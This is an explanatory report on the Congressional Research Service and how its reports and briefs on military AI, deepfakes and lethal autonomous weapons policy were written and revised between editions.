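# Congressional Research Service reports on AI, national security and autonomous weapons

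## What the Congressional Research Service is and how Congress uses its work

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is the research staff of the US Congress. It is part of the Library of Congress and works for both parties in both chambers. Its analysts answer questions from members, committees and their aides on almost any subject Congress might legislate on, and most of those answers stay private. CRS also writes reports and short briefs for all of Congress, which anyone can now read online. Since 2018, some of these have covered military AI, autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the sale of advanced chips to China.

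Congress created the Legislative Reference Service, the forerunner of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), in 1914 to look things up for its members. Members later wanted help judging legislation too, and the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 gave the office its present name and a much larger job. This history comes from *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, an article in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter whose writers want a better-equipped Congress. Under the office's charter (2 U.S.C. 166), CRS specialists help committees decide whether a bill is advisable, estimate its effects and compare other ways of getting the same result. They may also start research without a request.

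The Librarian of Congress appoints the director of CRS, but the service's charter requires the Librarian to give it "complete research independence". Bryan Steil, who chairs the House committee that oversees CRS, cited that guarantee at a hearing in June 2026, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. The charter also requires CRS to hire without regard to political affiliation and solely on fitness for the job, as the Congressional Research Service (2023) told its House overseers in written answers after an earlier hearing.

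CRS had $136.1 million for fiscal 2026, including funding for 641 full-time posts, according to the Library of Congress' *Fiscal 2027 Budget Justification* (2026). It used 591 of those posts in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025). That year, its staff answered more than 76,000 congressional requests, issued over 1,100 new products, updated more than 1,900 old ones, wrote 5,407 bill summaries and ran 308 seminars. The director is Karen Donfried, a former assistant secretary of state who had earlier spent ten years on the CRS staff. She took over in September 2024 after years of complaints about turnover and morale, according to Roll Call's *New director named to lead Congressional Research Service* (2024). Her term is ten years, former CRS analyst Kevin Kosar wrote in The Hill.

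The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also works for Congress, but it audits federal programs, recommends changes to the agencies that run them and tracks whether the agencies comply. CRS does not conduct audits or make recommendations. GAO is also much bigger. It requested $860 million for fiscal 2027 (Roll Call, *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama*, 2026), about six times what the Library requested for CRS. The president nominates GAO's head, subject to a Senate vote, and *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026) describes how uncertain that vote can be. Unlike both offices, think tanks choose their own subjects, raise their own money and often promote particular policies.

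### How CRS makes a publication

Managers assign each analyst a portfolio of subjects, taking into account what interests Congress. An analyst who repeatedly gets the same question from different offices has a good reason to write one answer for everybody. When an analyst leaves, CRS gives the subject to a colleague with overlapping knowledge. CRS acknowledged in its 2023 answers that this can delay updates to existing reports and the drafting of new ones.

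A handful of people write most of what CRS publishes on AI and defense. Kelley Sayler, an analyst in advanced technology and global security, is the main author on military AI and autonomous weapons. Laurie Harris covers AI as a science and technology policy issue and has written with Sayler on deepfakes. Karen Sutter, a specialist in Asian trade and finance, writes about China and export controls on chips. Daniel Hoadley co-wrote the first edition of the 2018 report on AI and national security while he was a visiting fellow from the US Air Force, and Sayler later took over the report.

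A draft goes from its author to peers, then to supervisors and research division managers, and then to a central office that reviews drafts for all of CRS. People write the drafts. CRS spent two years testing six AI models on about 1,000 bills to see if they could write its bill summaries, and Donfried told the House in June 2026 that under 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reported the figures. The figures combine two years of tests done while models were improving very quickly, so they are better evidence of how strict CRS is than of what the newest models can do. CRS plans to test five more AI products in fiscal 2027.

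What comes out of review takes one of several forms, and three of them matter for AI and defense:

| Format | Identifier begins with | Length and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Report | R | Long, with footnotes; covers a subject in depth |
| In Focus | IF | About two pages; a brief for a reader in a hurry |
| Insight | IN | A short note on a current event |

CRS launched In Focus and Insight in 2014 because congressional offices had asked for shorter products. The CRS brief on autonomous weapons is an In Focus labeled "Defense Primer", the label CRS uses for In Focus products on basic defense subjects.

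When the facts change, the author of a Congressional Research Service (CRS) publication revises the text, and CRS gives it a new date but keeps the same identifier. Readers then see the old edition only if they look for it. *Legislative Branch* (2025), a CRS report on the budget for Congress's own agencies, came out in July 2025 as R48612 and kept that number after an update in March 2026. A citation to a CRS report on AI therefore needs both the number and the date to identify the text. The date is especially important because updates outnumber new products by nearly two to one.

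### From private circulation to open access

When a member asks for a memorandum, a briefing or a quick answer by phone, CRS keeps both the question and the answer confidential. "No one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS," Donfried told the Committee on House Administration. Reports, In Focus briefs and Insights go to all of Congress, and for a long time they officially went no further. In the decades after 1970, CRS had often released its nonconfidential reports to the public and even sold a magazine about its research. Its managers later pulled back from public view, and a citizen who wanted a report had to ask a member of Congress for it or find a leaked copy.

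Outsiders posted the reports instead. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, posted so many that Kosar guessed he might have 75% of them. In the R Street Institute's *Should Congressional Research Service reports be public?*, Kosar complained that almost nobody outside Washington knew where to look.

Congress ended this in March 2018, when a spending law, P.L. 115-141, required the Library to put the reports on a public website. Catalogers at East Carolina University's ECU Libraries note that the site provides every version since 2018. The Library of Congress' *The 2025 Congress.gov Top 25 and Year in Review* (2026) records that the Library moved CRS products onto Congress.gov, the main public site for legislation, in March 2025. The Library now also offers them as ordinary web pages and through a data feed.

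EveryCRSReport.com, an independent site that the advocacy group Demand Progress started in 2016, is still handier for comparing two editions of a report. It marks deleted text with a red strikethrough and new text in blue, so a reader can quickly see what an analyst dropped or added after, say, a change in Pentagon policy.

### The neutrality rule and the tax report of 2012

CRS reports do not recommend policies to Congress. Joe Jaroscak, a CRS analyst, stated this rule at the start of his testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026: "CRS takes no position on the desirability of any specific policy" (Jaroscak 2026, *Examining Local Needs in Disaster Recovery*). After describing a problem, analysts list options with the case for and against each, or pose questions under a heading such as "Issues for Congress".

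The rule is slightly at odds with the charter, under which CRS is supposed to help committees determine whether a proposal is advisable. The two can be reconciled if CRS supplies the analysis and the committee makes the decision. But this doesn't settle how far an analyst may go in stating a finding that plainly favors one side, a question CRS had to face publicly in 2012.

In September of that year, CRS issued a report by its economist Thomas Hungerford on top income tax rates since 1945. Hungerford found no sign that cutting the top rates was associated with faster economic growth. Senate Republicans objected to the method and some of the wording, and CRS withdrew the report later that month. It reissued the report in December with the same conclusions and, according to First Branch Forecast, some watered-down language added.

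CRS withdrew Hungerford's report even though he had made no recommendation and had only reported a statistical result, which the rule allows. To its credit, CRS kept the finding. But the report was unavailable in the last weeks of a presidential campaign in which top tax rates were a central issue, when members would have had the most use for it.

Critics say that episodes like this one taught analysts to avoid controversy. A 2004 memorandum had already required staff to be neutral whenever they spoke in public, and some of them read it as an order to "take no positions and reach no conclusions". In 2006 an analyst who had accurately described a report on whistleblowers to a journalist was moved to another part of the Library after a committee chair complained. Kosar says that for a time managers told analysts not to end a report with a section called "conclusion". In 2019 the president of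 the CRS staff union testified that reviewers told some authors to report only what others had said, and that authors had begun cutting back ambitious work before anyone asked them to.

These accounts all come from people who had quarrels with management, and none is recent enough to cover Donfried's time as director. But they agree with one another, and CRS has reason to fear annoying members of Congress, because after the Republicans won the House in 1994, Congress cut the CRS staff by more than 20% and closed another of its research offices, the Office of Technology Assessment.

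CRS describes itself differently. The Library of Congress website says CRS analysts examine all sides of an issue and present the impact of the policy alternatives. In 2023 CRS told its overseers that it encourages staff to attend academic conferences and publish privately, as long as this creates no actual or apparent conflict with their duties. In June 2026 Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that CRS promises members nonpartisan, objective and authoritative research. These statements do not really address the union's complaint, which was about analysis that reviewers discourage before it reaches Congress. Outsiders cannot check that complaint because drafts are not public.

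### The dismissal of the Librarian of Congress

In May 2025 President Trump fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, who had appointed Donfried, and named Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, to replace her. According to an Associated Press story that MarketBeat carried, lawmakers and aides worried in particular about CRS, because an executive branch official in charge of the Library might be able to interfere with its research or find out what members had been asking.

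So far there is no sign that either happened. Robert Newlen, the Library's second-in-command, became acting Librarian and was still testifying to Congress in that role in March 2026. He had been interim director of CRS before Donfried (Library of Congress, *Robert Randolph Newlen*, 2026). Donfried remained director. In *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request* (Newlen, 2026), he assured appropriators that CRS had continued to give members nonpartisan analysis.

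The output figures are consistent with that. CRS answered about 75,000 requests in fiscal 2024 and over 76,000 in fiscal 2025, which included almost five months after the firing. The number of bill summaries fell from about 6,500 to 5,407, but it had been falling since 2022, when CRS wrote 9,652. A member could have stopped asking sensitive questions without a noticeable change in these counts.

Under the current rules, whoever controls the Library of Congress picks the next director of CRS, and it is still legally unsettled whether a president may remove officials inside the Library. In June 2026 the Supreme Court let the head of the Copyright Office, whom the administration had also tried to fire, stay in her post while she fights the case, but it did not decide that question (Roll Call, *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*, 2026). Three weeks earlier the House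 had passed a bill that would let congressional leaders appoint the Librarian (Roll Call, *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power*, 2026). The bill went to the Senate, and LegiScan's *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* page still listed the House text as the latest version in September 2026.

### What anyone can measure about use

Most congressional use of CRS is not visible to the public. The agency's counts for 2022, as listed by Kosar, include 479 in-person briefings, 2,754 confidential memoranda, 22,212 answers by phone and 36,222 by email. That year CRS also produced 1,093 reports and other products for general distribution, or about one for every 56 of the roughly 61,700 private responses. This ratio exaggerates the gap, since an email may take ten minutes and hundreds of people may read a single report, but the published reports are still only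 a small part of what CRS tells Congress.

Request counts also don't measure the quality of CRS's responses. The closest measure of satisfaction in the 2023 answers comes from evaluations of CRS seminars early in fiscal 2023. In these, 96% of congressional participants agreed that the information was useful, and 93% said they would recommend the seminar. CRS called the numbers preliminary and did not say how many people had responded. The evaluations cover seminars rather than reports, and only people who chose to attend could respond, so an aide who finds CRS too slow or too bland would not be in the sample.

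Better evidence is hard to get. Congressional offices discourage staff from answering surveys, and First Branch Forecast notes that researchers have rarely been inside those offices to watch how aides look for information. The newsletter suggests following a 2017 project by the British Parliament's science office, which surveyed 157 people about how they use research. The newsletter also argues that American aides are too pressed for time to browse the CRS website first, and that a long report takes up their time before they know whether it will help. That seems plausible and would explain the demand for two-page briefs, but it is based on the writers' experience with staff and on interviews for a software project.

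The influence of a particular publication is even harder to trace. An aide can read the brief on autonomous weapons, call Sayler with a follow-up question and change a line in a defense bill, and no public record will connect the three. Outsiders can find cases where a member or a committee cites a CRS report by name, in a hearing or in a document that accompanies a bill. Those citations prove that someone had the report available, but they rarely show whether it changed anyone's mind.

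## The survey reports on military AI, emerging technologies and deepfakes

In April 2018 Daniel Hoadley, the visiting Air Force fellow, and Nathan Lucas, a CRS research manager, wrote the first edition of report R45178, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018). Congress had just begun to hold hearings on military AI, and the report surveyed the whole subject for members who were new to it. Sayler revised it until November 2020. Her last known edition (2020) is the tenth version and is 39 pages long.

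### What counts as AI, and what the military wants it for

Sayler starts by conceding that researchers have no agreed definition of AI. Congress had tried to settle the matter in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2019, the yearly law that sets defense policy, but the five-part definition in Section 238 applies only to that section. It is also wide enough to include an ordinary spam filter, since a system qualifies if it can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. The same section required the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by August 13, 2019. Aftergood (2019) pointed out that December, in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS*, that the department had missed the deadline, and a year later Sayler reported that there was still no official definition.

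She also distinguished narrow AI, which handles specific problems such as recognizing images, from general AI, which would match human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. She classed every system then in existence as narrow.

Much of the work the Department of Defense (DOD) wanted narrow AI to do was clerical. Project Maven, which began in April 2017, aimed to search drone footage for hostile activity and spare analysts hours of watching it. The Air Force fed sensor data from F-35 engines into software that predicts when a part will need replacing. Army analysts had saved about $100 million a year by studying 10% of the shipping requests for spare parts, and the Army hoped IBM's Watson software could study all of them.

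Other projects were more directly related to combat. DOD had tested a swarm of 103 small drones dropped from the air, and the Navy was testing Sea Hunter, an unmanned ship that tracks submarines. Some analysts put Sea Hunter's running costs at about $20,000 a day, against $700,000 for a destroyer. That comparison overstates Sea Hunter's cost advantage, since a destroyer does much more than track submarines.

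### Obstacles at home and rivals abroad

Sayler groups the obstacles to adoption under technology, process, personnel and culture. A commercial self-driving car relies on good maps and GPS, but a military vehicle may have neither. DOD took an average of 91 months to get from its first analysis of a system to a working version, while companies typically deliver software in six to nine months. When the Government Accountability Office asked 12 companies why they avoided DOD contracts, all of them mentioned the complexity of the buying process. Specialists could earn more elsewhere. Some also objected to the work, and in 2018 Google's employees persuaded the company to leave Project Maven.

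R45178's account of how the military buys and fields AI still looks useful. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a test case and identifies eight bottlenecks that the military must get past. R45178's account of culture is badly out of date. It describes companies turning away from the Pentagon, but in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the AI company Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed DOD to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

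Sayler ranks China as by far the closest competitor to the United States. A 2017 Chinese plan called for a core AI industry worth about $21.7 billion by 2020 and world leadership by 2030. The Chinese government can also steer companies and universities more directly than the US government can, and in 2017 it set up a commission to move civilian technology into the military. Sayler lists weaknesses too. China had not fought a war for decades, and commanders who mistrust their subordinates may also mistrust machines. Its AI papers ranked only 34th in the world by citations, but that ranking covers papers from 2011 to 2015, so it reflects Chinese research from more than a decade ago.

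Russia was well behind, though it planned to robotize 30% of its military equipment by 2025. Its military spending had fallen by 20% in 2017, and no Russian firm made a list of the top 100 AI startups. Some analysts thought this lag might matter less because Russia had become seriously disruptive in cyberspace without ever leading in internet technology.

### Three forecasts about combat

Hoadley and Lucas closed the report with three forecasts of AI's effect on combat, and Sayler kept them almost word for word.

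Under the first, AI has minimal effect because it may prove too unsafe to use, commanders may resist it, or progress may stall. Some experts thought existing algorithms would reach their full potential "in another 10 years". CRS credited this to Dai Kim, a Pentagon computing official whom it interviewed in October 2017. The 2020 edition kept the same phrase, so the predicted limit moved more than two years later without a new argument.

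The second forecast is that AI will change warfare gradually. It will make existing weapons faster and help staff cope with too much data, but people will stay on the battlefield and in charge. Any advantage may be brief, since rivals can buy the same commercial technology.

The forecast that AI will revolutionize warfare rests on the idea that information now decides wars. Machines would plan and fight at the tactical level while humans set strategy, and large numbers of cheap systems would beat a few expensive ones. Supporters of this view expect faster and better decisions. Others who accept the premise fear that combat could become too fast for humans to control, that each side would have a reason to strike first, or that two unpredictable systems could start a fight by accident.

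According to the summary, a small number of analysts expect AI to have minimal impact, and most expect at least an evolutionary one. CRS did not poll analysts for this breakdown, and Sayler writes that it is difficult to find an expert who thinks AI will be inconsequential in the long run. The forecast of minimal impact amounts to a list of things that could go wrong.

Later events are evidence against it. The 2020 edition still described AI as not yet having entered combat "in a serious way", even though the report opens with Project Maven's use in Iraq and Syria. In August 2026, Steckler wrote that AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones were reshaping the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East. This fits the revolutionary camp's point about cheap weapons in large numbers, but it doesn't establish the much bigger claim that humans are losing control of war.

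### The missing budget line

DOD's budget tables divide research money into lines called program elements, and AI has no line of its own. In fiscal 2019, some AI money was in lines such as "High Performance Computing Modernization Program", and some was in the budgets of larger systems that contain AI. Members of Congress therefore can't look up how much the Pentagon spends on AI.

Hoadley and Lucas suggested that Congress might consider a separate budget line to make the spending visible. CRS had dropped the suggestion by the January 2019 edition, which instead describes the missing line as an impediment and adds that a dedicated one "may lead to a false precision". EveryCRSReport.com's marked comparison of the 2018 and 2019 texts shows the change.

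The worry makes sense because the military rarely buys AI by itself. If the Air Force bought a drone with software that recognizes vehicles, an accountant could count as AI only the software, the software plus the camera and computer, or the whole aircraft. A single budget line would give Congress a total that looked exact but depended on that choice.

The totals in R45178 already have this problem. Sayler writes that DOD's unclassified AI investments grew from just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 to $2.5 billion in fiscal 2021. She took the first figure from Govini, a data company, and the report's January 2019 edition had described it as spending on AI contracts. The second comes from DOD's budget request and, as she notes, includes autonomy. So the fourfold increase comes from comparing one company's tally of contracts with a request for a wider category. AI spending probably did rise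 a lot, but these two numbers aren't enough to determine by how much. The Cipher Brief's *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI* repeated both figures without mentioning that the second includes autonomy.

DOD's inspector general found in June 2020 that each military service used a different definition of AI, and that people within the same service sometimes disagreed. Sayler added this finding to the last edition. The finding suggests that Congress needs a common rule for what counts as AI, whether or not it creates a budget line.

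### What changed between editions, and the sentence that did not

| Edition of R45178 | Latest DOD spending figure | Treatment of a separate AI budget line | Time until general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Just over $600 million (FY2016) | Congress may consider one | "many decades" |
| January 2019 | Over $800 million (FY2017) | Would help, but risks false precision | "many decades" |
| November 2019 | $927 million (FY2020) | Same | "many decades" |
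| November 2020 | $2.5 billion (FY2021, with autonomy) | Same, plus the inspector general's finding | "many decades" |

CRS made its largest changes in the first revision. Hoadley and Lucas had reported that DOD had not acted on advice to set up an AI center. By January 2019 DOD was establishing the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and the new edition described the center's duties. CRS also added a section on deepfakes.

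CRS also softened the language. In April 2018 it wrote that AI "is also unpredictable", and nine months later it changed this to "may also be unpredictable". It first wrote that China "is aggressively pursuing" American AI investments, then that China "is reported to be" doing so. It also cut a remark that broad regulation of AI may not be appropriate, which the neutrality rule required because the remark was close to policy advice. The hedge about unpredictability was a mistake, because both editions include a clear example of unpredictable behavior. An image classifier correctly recognized a panda, then confidently labeled it a gibbon after researchers added distortion too faint for a person to see.

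The forecast in the last column stayed the same through all of these revisions: experts "generally agree that it will be many decades" before anyone develops general AI. The next sentence in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) reports that venture capitalists invested $8 billion in American AI in 2018. A year later Sayler changed this to $18.5 billion for 2019, so she had evidently reread the paragraph and seen no reason to question the forecast.

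For the forecast, Hoadley and Lucas relied on a White House report from October 2016, which they cited as "Ibid., pp. 7-9", meaning the work in the previous note. By November 2020, CRS had inserted a new note just before that one, citing an April 2020 guide from the Pentagon's AI center. The "Ibid." now pointed to the guide, with the same page numbers, which made a four-year-old forecast look about six months old. This was almost certainly an editing slip.

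By December 2026 a single commercial model can write software, prove new theorems, interpret photographs and work through long computer tasks with little help. People still disagree about whether such models have human-level intelligence, partly because they remain unreliable at some things that people find easy. Even if they don't have it, the forecast was far too slow. "Many decades" from 2018 means the 2040s at the earliest, and the claim that every AI system is narrow is already false. A member who relied on R45178 would have treated general AI as a problem for a much later Congress.

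### AI as one emerging technology among six

Four months before the last edition of R45178, Sayler (2020) published *Emerging Military Technologies* (R46458), a broader report that compares AI with other new weapons and technologies. She asks Congress to consider how much funding these technologies need and how stable it should be, who should manage them, and how DOD can recruit technology workers and buy fast-changing products. She also raises regulation and theft by rivals. Most of these questions also appear in R45178, so the broader report continued much of its policy agenda. Sayler revised R46458 in November 2022 and published the latest known edition in February 2024.

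Its two-page companion, IF11105, is revised more often. LegiStorm's record of Sayler's *Defense Primer* (2024) shows nine revisions between February 2019 and November 2024. The November 2024 text has a few paragraphs each on AI, autonomous weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed energy, biotechnology and quantum technology.

These technologies were at very different stages. Narrow AI was already in use for intelligence, logistics and cyber operations. Russia had fielded hypersonic weapons, which fly at least five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight, but the United States had not. Lasers and microwave weapons could provide a cheap defense against swarms of drones. Gene editing might improve soldiers' performance or help more people make biological weapons. Quantum sensors could in theory reveal submarines, but the quantum states they depend on are very fragile.

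The primer doesn't rank the six technologies, so a member of Congress has to work out from the details which one needs attention first. The details on hypersonic weapons are good. Sayler gives names and dates and describes a disagreement among analysts. Some fear that short flight times and unpredictable paths could cause a war by mistake, while others think little has changed because Russia and China can already hit the United States with ballistic missiles.

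The coverage of AI is weaker. Sayler mentions faster reactions, better use of data and swarming as benefits, but the only danger she explains is bias from training data. She omits the distorted panda example and R45178's discussion of stolen software and of systems that all fail in the same way at once. She also does not mention generative AI, although chatbots had become a mass product two years earlier.

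The primer's definitions also make the chatbots of 2024 hard to classify. In the primer, a narrow system can do only the specific task for which it was trained, and a general one could do many tasks, including some outside its training. Sayler writes that general AI and superintelligence "do not yet—and may never—exist". Yet the chatbots of 2024 could already translate, write code and summarize contracts without separate training for each job. They were plainly not narrow by her definition, and they came close to her description of general AI.

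CRS appears to have kept the sentence saying that superintelligence may never exist. It is still there in *The Most Important Technologies for Defense and Intelligence*, the Russian commentator Vladimir Ovchinsky's (2026) translation of an edition dated November 13, 2026, for the newspaper Zavtra. Zavtra is a weak source for an American government text, but the date fits CRS's own list of AI products from a week later, which runs from newest to oldest and puts IF11105 at the top of the defense group. "May never" is a safer claim about superintelligence than "many decades" was about general AI because it sets no date, but it doesn't help Congress decide how soon to prepare.

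Trade press coverage such as Army Recognition's *U.S. Congress Signals Where the Next U.S. Wars Will Be Won* (2026) gives CRS too much credit when it treats the primer's January 2026 edition as a sign of where lawmakers would direct money and oversight. CRS analysts choose what to explain to Congress. Such coverage suggests that contractors and officers are reading the primer, but it isn't evidence that members of Congress act on it.

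### Deepfakes

CRS added a section on deepfakes to R45178 in January 2019. That section soon led to a separate brief, *Deep Fakes and National Security* (IF11333), by Sayler and Laurie Harris. CRS updated the brief up to 2023.

Sayler and Harris explain how generative adversarial networks produce forgeries by having two neural networks compete. One network makes fake images. The other receives a mix of fake and real images and tries to tell them apart. Whenever the second network succeeds, the first adjusts, and over many rounds the fakes improve until the second can do no better than guess.

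The same contest makes detection hard, since a forger can train against any new detector. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded detection tools anyway. Its Media Forensics program looked for signs of manipulation and tried to work out how the forger had made the change. By November 2020, Sayler's report also described a second program, SemaFor, meant to trace a fake to its source and judge whether it was malicious. These goals are sensible because a film studio and a foreign intelligence service may use the same software.

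R45178 lists false news reports, damage to public trust and the blackmail of diplomats as threats. Sayler also warns that AI could combine a soldier's or official's purchases, credit reports and online traces into a profile that an enemy could use to pressure them.

The brief on deepfakes also covers the dispute over regulating social media platforms. Supporters of regulation want platforms to label or authenticate what users post, because forgeries spread there. Opponents worry that making companies check where every video came from could harm privacy and free speech.

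The explanation of competing networks no longer describes most leading image and video generators. Many of these use diffusion, which doesn't require a second network to detect fakes. A network learns to remove noise from pictures, then starts from pure noise and cleans it up step by step, guided by a written description. The user needs no technical skill and often needs only a photograph of the victim. Many forgeries now begin with a request to a commercial service, which Congress can regulate directly, whereas the debate about platforms concerns fakes that are already spreading.

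### Whether shorter briefs have replaced the surveys

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) keeps a list of its main AI products. The February 2025 edition, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), already left out R45178 but still included the deepfakes brief. The edition of November 20, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), left out both. The list is only a selection, and omitting a report doesn't withdraw it, but the list does show which products CRS now directs congressional aides to when they ask about AI.

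The defense group on that list grew from four products to 12 between the two editions. Eight of the 12 are In Focus briefs, two are Insights and one is a video. The only long report, R46458, is nearly three years old and covers much more than AI.

Several of the newer briefs each cover one part of R45178's subject. The last edition of the survey describes a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that DOD has since folded into the office of its Chief Digital and AI Officer. Sayler's December 2025 Insight (IN12615) covers that office's realignment. Catherine Theohary and colleagues cover the cyber and AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 NDAA in an April 2026 brief (IF13197). A June 2026 brief by Kristy Kamarck and colleagues (IF13241) covers AI's implications for the size and makeup of the armed forces, which R45178 hardly touched. Other briefs cover AI agents in cyberattacks and Chinese AI models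 in federal agencies.

These reports are more useful than the old survey, R45178, to an aide with a vote coming up, because they are current and each covers a decision Congress may face. But they don't replace it, because none of the defense reports is devoted to how military AI fails, how much DOD spends on it or how it is affecting combat. R45178 covered all three, but its information is from 2020.

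## The brief on US autonomous weapons policy and its revisions

CRS's main publication on autonomous weapons is a two-page brief by Sayler, *Defense Primer: U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (IF11150). Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The brief explains the rules for them in Directive 3000.09, which DOD issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

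The Congressional Research Service explains in the March 26, 2026 edition of the brief that US policy does not prohibit LAWS, although a number of news reports have claimed it does. The military may build and use them if they pass DOD's tests and reviews. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. A 2018 US government paper, which Sayler quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term that can mean different things for different weapons and settings. A commander may exercise the required judgment by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets.

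### How the rules apply to three weapons

The directive classifies weapons by the human operator's role, regardless of how advanced the technology is. If a pilot chooses an enemy tank and fires a missile that steers itself to it, that "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop", because a person selected the target. A ship's defensive gun that detects an incoming missile and opens fire while a sailor watches, ready to stop it, is "human on the loop". A drone that a commander sends to search an area for enemy radars and attack them without checking back is "human out of the loop". Only the drone is in the category Sayler calls LAWS.

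The requirement for human judgment applies to all three. DOD must also test the hardware and software of weapons the directive covers, to check that they work against an enemy who is trying to defeat them. The tests should show that a weapon finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it breaks off or asks for human input if it can't. If machine learning later changes how the weapon operates, DOD must test it again.

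The drone also needs approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

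Readers cannot tell from the two-page brief whether the gun needs the same approval, because Sayler writes only that the review applies to "covered" systems. The directive itself exempts ordinary semi-autonomous weapons such as the missile, as well as supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles and other objects. A supervised gun that selected people as targets would need the review.

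### Two definitions in one brief

Sayler opens the brief with her own definition of LAWS as systems that use sensors and algorithms to identify a target independently and destroy it with an onboard weapon "without manual human control of the system". A few paragraphs later she gives the directive's definition, which depends on whether the weapon needs further human intervention once activated.

The difference matters for the ship's gun, which fits the opening definition because nobody aims it in automatic mode. Sayler contrasts LAWS with supervised weapons like this one, which the directive treats as a kind of autonomous weapon. She also writes that the directive defines "LAWS", but the term it defines is "autonomous weapon system", and such a system need not be lethal.

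Whether the United States has these weapons can depend on how they are defined. *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, is by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon. They note that in the 1980s the Pentagon fielded the Patriot missile system and a shipborne defensive gun, both of which can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. If these count, the country has had autonomous weapons for about 40 years. In a companion brief, *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (IF11294), Sayler instead writes that the United States developed LAWS in the 1980s but no longer has any, citing the Defense Innovation Board, a group of Pentagon advisers.

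Horowitz and Kahn would ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and attacking targets, rather than whether it is autonomous. This is an improvement on CRS's categories, which label a drone "out of the loop" whether it may attack one type of radar in a small patch of desert or any armed person in a city, though the first is much less worrying. But a law or review process still needs a cutoff, so someone has to decide how much discretion triggers the senior review.

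Governments also disagree about the definition of LAWS. Sayler explains in IF11294 that some reserve the term for machines with human-level cognition. China supports a ban on using LAWS, but it defines them as indiscriminate weapons that no human oversees or can stop. The law of war would already prohibit such weapons, so China could accept the ban without giving up much.

CRS used to offer members a longer report, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Issues for Congress* (R44466), which Nathan Lucas wrote before he co-wrote the survey R45178. Sayler listed it as further reading in the September 2022 version of the brief but had removed it by May 2023. By March 2026 she had also removed IF11294 and the question of what role the United States should play in international talks.

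### How one sentence changed

In the Congressional Research Service's November 2021 edition, republished by the US Naval Institute's news site, Sayler wrote that the United States "does not currently have LAWS in its inventory", but later editions state this less definitely.

| Edition of IF11150 | Whether the United States has LAWS | Whether it is developing them |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | "does not currently have LAWS in its inventory" | "is not currently developing LAWS" |
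| May 2023 | "does not currently have LAWS in its inventory" | Asks whether to "initiate or accelerate" development |
| February 2024 | "is not known to currently have LAWS in its inventory" | Same question |
| January 2025 | "is not known to currently have LAWS in its inventory" | Same question |
| March 2026 | Officials "have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed LAWS" | Asks whether to "slow or accelerate" development |

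By February 2024, CRS had changed "does not have" to "is not known to have", and it repeated the new wording in January 2025. The new wording is a claim about public knowledge rather than the arsenal, so it would stay true even if the military had such a weapon in secret. Sayler may have learned something that made her doubt the old sentence, or she may have decided that an analyst who publishes from open sources could never really support it. The change doesn't prove that the military acquired LAWS in 2023.

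The 2026 sentence is weaker still, since it covers weapons in development and reports only what officials have declined to confirm. The brief's closing questions are more revealing. Until 2025 Sayler asked whether the review process would be good enough "if the United States chooses to develop LAWS". In March 2026 she removed the "if" and asked whether to slow development, which makes sense only if some development has begun. So she seems to have stopped assuming that no American program exists. The change still isn't evidence of a program, and it came a month after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had brought the subject into the news.

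The revised directive of January 2023 explains many of the other edits. In September 2022 CRS reported that no weapon had ever gone through the senior review. By May 2023 it had removed that statement and rewritten its account of the review. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs had replaced the chairman, a new working group advised the reviewers, and DOD's ethical principles for AI now applied to autonomous weapons. Sayler also dropped a useful detail from the 2022 edition, which noted that a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. No later edition mentions this limit, so members of Congress can't tell from the brief whether it still applies.

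Other passages hardly changed. Sayler described LAWS as "not yet in widespread development" in 2021 and again in 2026. Every edition from 2022 on puts the number of countries seeking a ban at about 30, although the introduction refers to a growing number that want regulation or a ban.

### A ban, a legal minimum or the present rules

The brief gives the case for a ban one sentence, but Sayler covers it more fully in IF11294. Supporters of a ban argue that nobody would be properly accountable for what these weapons do, and that the weapons could not tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate. The analyst Paul Scharre adds that hacking, enemy deception or a software error could cause deaths that no operator could prevent. Opponents reply that the weapons may be more accurate than human-controlled ones and could keep fighting when an enemy jams communications,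 and that commanders would remain responsible for using them.

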